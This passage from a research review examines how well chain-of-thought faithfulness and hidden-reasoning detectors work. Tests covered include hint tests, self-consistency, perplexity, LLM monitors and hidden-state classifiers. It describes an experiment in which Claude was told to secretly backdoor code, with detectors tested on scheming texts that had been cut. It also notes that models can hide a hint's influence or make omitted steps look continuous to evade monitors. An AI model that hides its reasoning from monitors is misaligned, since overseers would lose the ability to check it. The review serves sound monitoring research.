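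A model can repeat a fault in its reasoning and still reach the right answer each time, so agreement on the final answer doesn't reveal the fault. In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one solution, the model tried a single example for n = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When they regenerated solutions to problems where such shortcuts had appeared, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% of solutions in general.

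### Does majority voting favour faithful reasoning?

A majority vote would filter out unfaithful samples if they tended to disagree with one another. Mehta set out to test this on 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples each. Mehta used the measure described earlier, which counts a sample as faithful if its answer differs from the model's answer without reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithful share with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
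|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

The measurements don't support Mehta's conclusions that the effect of voting depends on the model, and that Claude reasons more genuinely but abandons right answers as it does so. The share of faithful reasoning should not depend on the number of samples, and for three of the models it hardly changed.

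Faulty answer extraction is a more likely explanation for at least some of Claude's results. The program searched for a marked answer or certain phrases, and otherwise took the last number. If it picked the wrong number, the sample would usually count as both wrong and faithful. An accuracy of 78% on grade-school problems is suspiciously low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since the older GPT-4.1 gets about 95%. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with exactly 100 problems.

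The measure also uses only the answers, so it cannot distinguish a derivation of 72 from an invented justification for it. A better test would add a hint, draw many samples, and check whether samples with the majority answer acknowledge the hint more often than the other samples do.

### Faithfulness tests as consistency tests

The weakness in Mehta's measure is an extreme case of a more general problem. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the common tests of faithfulness do not measure it, because they compare outputs without examining the computation that produced them. A model could use one process to answer and another to explain, and still give consistent outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say these tests measure "self-consistency", meaning consistency between outputs under different conditions,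 not agreement among repeated samples.

The tests covered 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, ignored nearly every edit, so it scored 100% on a hint test, where an unchanged answer counts as faithful, and 0% on a test that replaced its reasoning with dots, where an unchanged answer counts as unfaithful.

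"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" proposes CC-SHAP as an alternative to existing faithfulness tests. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This gets closer to the model's processing than the other tests do, but the paper still describes it as a measure of consistency.

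Their argument implies that a test that takes a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness will rate reasoning as more faithful where samples disagree more, even if the edit has no effect. For example, if a model's samples split 6–4, one sample from before such an edit and one from after will still differ 48% of the time, which is equal to the spread.

A hint test has the opposite bias. If the useless hint points to the less common answer, the model will appear to switch to it in 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of comparisons. Any of these samples that don't mention the hint will count as unfaithful, even though the hint had no effect. Either test can produce a correlation with self-consistency variance that is unrelated to the reasoning. Drawing many samples in both conditions, as Macar and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

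### Is an unmentioned hint always unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests for a different reason. No short text can list everything that affected a model's answer, so a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The steps it does state may still have helped produce the answer.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. They measure the direct route by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect route by leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the hinted reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect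 is 0.35.

With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning text therefore influenced the answer rather than just being added to one already settled. Macar and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing the hint partway through.

This is a good argument against treating every omission as post-hoc reasoning. But the text can influence the answer and still mislead a reader about where the answer came from. A text whose steps led to the result may satisfy someone checking a calculation, but it will give the wrong impression to someone who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered.

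A second argument uses repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If n samples follow the hint and c of them mention it, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For Google's Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, the value approached 0.9 at k = 16. The researchers take the steady rise as a sign that the model uses the hint in every run but only sometimes has room to mention it.

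A model can score high on faithful@16 even when most of its samples omit the hint. If 8 of 64 samples mention it, for example, the score is still 0.91. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the score barely rose for two less conspicuous hints, which they think would be unlikely if models were only faithful at random. But it would also barely rise if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

The judge used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of the real mentions. Repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely, since a judge that wrongly flags 5% of texts would wrongly flag at least one of 16 texts 56% of the time. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on texts without any hint-related words and got similar results, but this does not correct the faithful@k figures.

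The sampling experiment suggests that repeated samples can be useful even when their answers all agree. If ten samples follow a hint but only one mentions it, the answers have zero spread, but reading all ten texts could reveal the hint's influence.

### Training models to be consistent

If contradictions between related prompts reveal a bias, developers could also train models to avoid them. Turpin suggested penalising inconsistent explanations in 2023, and *Position* develops the idea into a general training objective. A function φ compares the outputs for two related prompts and is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

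$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, 𝓛 is the usual training objective, and λ sets the weight of consistency. For a hint, the two prompts contain the same question with and without the professor's opinion, and the answers should match. For a pair of reversed questions, they should be opposite.

The same approach can test stated reasoning. In the television example from the first section, changing the 30% to 50% should change the model's answer from 7.2% to 12%. If it still answers 7.2%, the calculation probably did not determine the original answer.

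Consistency does not guarantee a correct answer or faithful reasoning. In the earlier example, 40% of samples gave the wrong answer B without the hint and 100% did with it, so the average φ is −0.6. Training could raise this to zero by teaching the model either to ignore the professor or to answer B every time. *Position* acknowledges that such solutions are possible and recommends keeping the usual objective alongside the new one. It also cites Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make models more inclined to agree with users.

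This kind of training could also weaken answer agreement as an indicator. Suppose the hint has no effect, and the samples split 6–4 with or without it. Two random answers differ 48% of the time, so the average φ is −0.48. The objective penalises ordinary uncertainty as well as bias, so a model can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer every time, even on questions where disagreement among its samples used to be a useful warning.

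## What can be measured when a model's probabilities are hidden

Most of the experiments on perplexity used open models, which users can run themselves to get the full reasoning text and the probability of every token. The companies behind the strongest commercial models restrict access to both. Their customers can still sample answers and measure agreement, but any perplexity they compute may be based on a text other than the model's full reasoning, on another model's probabilities, or on both.

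### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

OpenAI has withheld token probabilities for its reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting probabilities for the answer text from both models, but only with reasoning turned off. Both threads are about the GPT-5 series, so the rule for GPT-6 may differ. OpenAI offers a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text.

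Anthropic also withholds the raw text. According to its documentation, Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default, and customers who ask for it get a summary. The *extended thinking* guide for the older Claude 4 models says that a different model writes the summary, and that the rare customer who needs the full text should contact the sales team.

In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user requests token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and gets an error message that the model does not support them. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about whether Gemini 4 supports them.

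Customers who measure only agreement may still be unable to control how varied the samples are. The user who quotes OpenAI's error message is unsure whether newer models obey the temperature setting or silently ignore it. If they ignore it, a customer who compares agreement at two temperatures is comparing two batches drawn at the same temperature.

### The perplexity of a summary

A customer could run a summary through an open model and compute its perplexity, but the result would measure how predictable the summariser's wording is. Suppose a model writes two reasoning texts of 1,000 tokens for the same question. In the first, every token has probability 0.95, for a perplexity of 1.05. In the second, the model is uncertain which of two formulas to use, and 200 of the tokens have probability only 0.4, which raises the perplexity to 1.25. If both summaries read "The model applied the interest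 formula and got 7.2%", they have the same perplexity, so the customer can't use it to detect the uncertainty in the second text.

Anthropic warns that the first lines of a Claude 4 summary are more detailed than the rest, and that the way it summarises may change. An update could therefore also shift the perplexity of the summaries even if the reasoning stayed the same.

Summaries are especially misleading about skipped steps. If a summary jumps from the question to the result, either the model skipped the calculation or the summariser left it out. A summariser can also hide a real gap in the reasoning by adding a connecting sentence.

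Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens, not just those in the summary, so customers can estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the bill. In Mallappa's experiment with a small DeepSeek model, length alone ranked right samples above wrong ones at least as well as token confidence did. This may not hold for commercial models, but a customer who has questions with known answers could test it cheaply.

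### Predicting a larger model's next step

In 2025, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether a small model can detect steps missing from a larger model's reasoning. They expected text with leaps of logic to be harder to predict than text in which each step follows from the last. The larger model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full reasoning, unlike the Claude models that followed it. The small model was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

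Claude solved programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. In some runs, the researchers also told it to hide a backdoor in the code, so that a secret input would produce a wrong result. They call the reasoning in these runs "scheming". From the original texts they made two kinds of altered text:

- For random cuts, they removed snippets from honest and scheming texts at several rates.
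- For "scheming-removed" texts, they had Claude delete the passages about the backdoor and keep the rest.

Their first method computes QwQ's perplexity on Claude's reasoning. In the second, QwQ predicts each sentence of the reasoning from the text before it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the prediction captures the intent of the real sentence. If QwQ succeeds on 40 of 50 sentences, the text scores 0.8. The second method takes far more computation, because a 50-sentence text needs 50 predictions and 50 judgements.

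The sentence method worked much better than perplexity. It separated intact honest texts from randomly cut ones almost perfectly, and honest texts from scheming-removed ones with an AUROC of 0.925. Average perplexity rose with the share of text removed, but individual texts varied so much that the groups overlapped heavily. On the scheming-removed texts, which the researchers consider perhaps the most realistic test, perplexity was little better than chance.

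The order of the averages also suggests that perplexity reflected something besides missing steps. The scheming texts, which discuss the backdoor openly, had a mean perplexity 20% higher than the honest ones. Deleting that discussion leaves a gap, which should have raised perplexity further, but it fell to a value between the two means. In the sentence method, too, QwQ predicted better after the deletion than before. QwQ was not given the instruction to add a backdoor, so any discussion of one was unexpected, and this apparently affected its predictions more than the gap did. Some of the remaining difference from the honest texts may come from traces of scheming that Claude failed to delete.

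Showing QwQ the programming problem made little difference to its perplexity, which surprised the researchers. The effect may be small because reasoning texts often restate the problem near the start, which gives QwQ most of the information anyway.

For comparison, they asked another small model, Qwen3-8B, whether each text skipped any reasoning. It answered yes for 13% of intact honest texts and 31% of honest texts with a fifth of the text removed. It also answered yes for 52% of intact scheming texts, so here too the odd subject seems to have been mistaken for missing reasoning.

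Ivanova, Wong and colleagues advise against using either method in its current form. They tested one set of models on one kind of task, and chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. They suggest that a company could flag texts whose perplexity is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. If the perplexities of good and bad texts overlap as much as they did in this study, that threshold would miss most bad texts. When both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are less than two standard deviations apart, it catches fewer than 16% of the bad texts.

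Deleting passages is also only a crude way to simulate reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A commenter on their post pointed out that a model that deliberately leaves something out could also make the rest look logical. The commenter suggested that a better test would use problems a model can solve without writing anything down, and give it a reason to hide how it solved them. Similarly, the researchers warn that a model trained to have predictable reasoning might learn to make its reasoning look continuous when it isn't.

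### Why second-model perplexity is harder to interpret

There is good reason to prefer a second model for detecting hidden steps. A model that computed a step without writing it down will still assign its own conclusion a high probability, so its perplexity stays low. A second model that has only the written text should assign that conclusion a lower probability.

The difference can be written exactly. Let p be the author model's probabilities for the next token and q the second model's. If the author samples at temperature 1, the expected contribution to the logarithm of second-model perplexity is

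$$-\sum_v p_v\ln q_v=\underbrace{-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v}_{\text{author's own uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}}_{\text{mismatch between the models}}$$

where v runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the author gives "42" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, while the second model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The author's uncertainty is 0.33 nats and the mismatch is 0.79, for a total of 1.12. The corresponding perplexities are 1.38 for the author's own probabilities and 3.06 for the second model's.

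A missing step can add to the mismatch, but the second model may also not know the subject, write the same calculation in another style, or be too weak to see why 42 follows. A reader can't tell from 3.06 alone which of these is the cause. The second model's ability matters more as the author model improves, because a much weaker model can find even complete reasoning hard to follow.

Comparing the reasoning with normal texts can rule out some of these causes, but not all at once. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues suggest two baselines, neither of which isolates missing steps. One uses reasoning from an older, trusted model, which can match the subject but differs in style and ability. The other uses the same model's reasoning on problems with checkable answers, which changes the subject.

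This may help explain why perplexity matched faithfulness labels poorly, and why its results there depended on the scoring model. Second-model perplexity was better at detecting wrong answers in Gorbett and Jana's experiment, where a mismatch between the models is useful whatever its cause. If a second model assigns an answer a low probability, that is some evidence that the answer is wrong, but little evidence of how the first model reached it.

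### Estimating uncertainty from a single text

A customer who has the reasoning text but no probabilities might try to judge the model's uncertainty by reading the text. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a set of nine tasks that test this and other kinds of reasoning-trace analysis, mostly on texts from Qwen3-32B. They compared GPT-5.2, used as an LLM monitor, with classifiers trained on word frequencies or on the activations of the model that wrote the text. They tested each method on both familiar data and data from a different source.

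One task is to estimate answer entropy partway through a text. The researchers stopped the reasoning after a sentence, added "So, the answer is:", and read the model's probabilities for the four options. The entropy of these probabilities is at most 1.39 nats. Each method then estimated this entropy from the text or activations up to that point. The estimates are scored by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

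| Method | Familiar questions | New questions (median of four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on activations | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |

The methods may detect relative uncertainty but get the scale wrong, as the researchers suggest, which could explain the negative R² values. Average entropy differed greatly between question sets, from 0.03 nats on a reading test to 0.45 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Suppose the true values have a variance of 0.01, and a method ranks them perfectly but estimates each one 0.2 too high. Its mean squared error is 0.04, so R² is 1 − 0.04/0.01 = −3.

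The target entropy also depends on how the added phrase is worded. When the researchers tried five versions of the phrase on five questions, the entropies from different versions had an average rank correlation of 0.62. This entropy describes one point in one text, not the spread of answers across samples.

A second task is closer to measuring answer agreement. The researchers drew at least 200 samples per question, mostly on moral dilemmas, and kept questions where the less common answer appeared in about 10% to 33% of samples. Each method received one reasoning text and classified its answer as the common or the rare one. The score is the share of positive cases identified multiplied by the share of negative cases identified, so random guessing gives 0.25. The best method reached about 0.51 on familiar data, and most scored barely above chance on new data. The word-frequency classifier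 was the most stable only because it scored about 0.24, roughly chance, on both.

Drawing more samples easily shows which answer a model usually gives. Qwen3-32B answered "yes" 77% of the time when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting. Ten new samples would have a 94% chance of including at least six "yes" answers, which would identify "no" as the less common answer. Agreement among samples therefore measures how often the model gives an answer, which no method could reliably determine from one text, and it doesn't require token probabilities.

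A third task is to determine whether a model gave an answer because the user had suggested it. The entropy of the answer during the reasoning predicted this with an AUROC of 0.83, about as well as the best methods. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, since the suggestion may simply sway the model when it is unsure.

Their selection of questions probably contributes to the effect. They drew 50 samples per moral dilemma with the suggestion in the prompt. The published counts imply that about half the samples followed the suggestion in 27 of the 32 test dilemmas where it had an effect, and about 72% did in the other 5. In the dilemmas used for comparison, about 96% of samples gave the same answer. Measuring only how often the samples agree would probably separate these groups well, but it would miss cases where a suggestion made nearly all the samples agree, and the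 set contains few of those.

The researchers also found that a test meant to detect hidden influence can end up measuring correctness instead. In an early version of a task with a professor's hint, some hints pointed to wrong answers, and LLM monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. When every hint pointed to the right answer, this shortcut no longer worked, and GPT-5.2 without examples scored 0.77 on familiar data and 0.46 on new data, on the scale where guessing gives 0.25.

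*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* presents five of the tasks, including answer entropy and atypical answers, and likewise reports that standard LLM monitors generalise poorly. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* covers all nine tasks and adds human reviewers, who often did no better than chance. No single method was best on every task, but combining all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

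### SIFT's results on closed models

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness detection on Claude-3 and GPT-4o, two closed models. SIFT is a classifier trained on hidden states, the activations inside a model as it processes a text. It relies on how fast these states change between layers and between tokens, how stable the model's attention is, and how early the final answer can be decoded.

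| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 | Claude-3 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.78 |
| One of six open models | Claude-3 or GPT-4o | 0.52–0.59 |
| Claude-3 | GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Claude-3 | 0.59 |

The paper gives the range for moving from open to closed models as 0.52 to 0.60, but the 0.60 comes from training on Claude-3, which is a closed model. With or without that figure, a detector trained on an open model was only slightly better than chance on a closed one.

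It is unclear how the researchers obtained their results for the closed models, which would otherwise be remarkable. In the appendices, they promise to release hidden states that they got from Claude-3 and GPT-4o through the companies' services, but they also list the lack of such access as a limitation of SIFT. They describe no features that could have replaced the hidden states. SIFT's features do not include perplexity, and the researchers mention drawing several outputs to infer a model's internal state only as an idea for future work.

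The size of the dataset also raises doubt, because the researchers calculate 15,000 texts from 750 questions, ten conditions and two models, but report results for eight models. One appendix also refers to "both models" and gives their sizes as 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The figures of 0.76 and 0.78 are therefore not good evidence that anyone can detect unfaithful reasoning in a closed model, with or without sample variance.

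The paper's main claim about randomness is also too broad. Mohammad and colleagues trained each detector four times with different random seeds and measured how often its verdicts changed. They compared this with changes caused by harmless edits, such as paraphrasing, and concluded that randomness accounts for over 80% of instability across all detectors. Their table supports this for only one of six detectors, where random seeds account for 0.232 of 0.282 total, or 82%. For the other five, including SIFT, the share is 27% to 30%. The randomness they call "sampling stochasticity" comes from training the detector, not from variation in the audited model's answers, so the result doesn't directly apply to self-consistency variance.

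### When different processes give the same outputs

Mohammad and colleagues also prove a simple theorem about detectors that use only a model's outputs. Let R(M) be the complete record of how a model M responds to a chosen set of tests, and let g be any rule that turns this record into a score. For a model M<sub>1</sub> whose stated reasoning produces its answers and a model M<sub>2</sub> whose reasoning is only for show,

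$$R(M_1)=R(M_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(R(M_1))=g(R(M_2))$$

The proof is that the same rule applied to the same record gives the same result. A larger detector or more data from the same tests cannot help.

In the television example, one model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3, while another might recall 7.2% and then write out the multiplication. If we only repeat the question, both models answer 7.2% every time, so no measure of agreement can distinguish them. The researchers classify consistency across samples as output-based.

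The theorem applies to perplexity too. Perplexity under a second model depends only on the text, so identical texts get identical scores. A model's own token probabilities contain more information than one text does, but they follow from how often the model would write each possible continuation. If two models have the same distribution of outputs, their token probabilities are also the same. When the probabilities are hidden, estimating them takes many samples, but the theorem would still apply if they were revealed.

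The theorem doesn't rule out that a richer set of tests would separate the two models. For example, the edited television question from the previous section would separate them if the second model still recalled 7.2%. The theorem also doesn't show that real models with faithful and unfaithful reasoning ever respond identically. Nor does it show that output-based scores are useless on average, since a score can rank most unfaithful texts correctly and still fail on the pairs the theorem describes.

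Access to hidden states can help only if the two models differ in a way that the detector measures. Mohammad and colleagues prove that a suitable detector exists whenever some internal measurement differs between the models. The proof does not identify that measurement or show that a detector trained on one pair of models would work on another.
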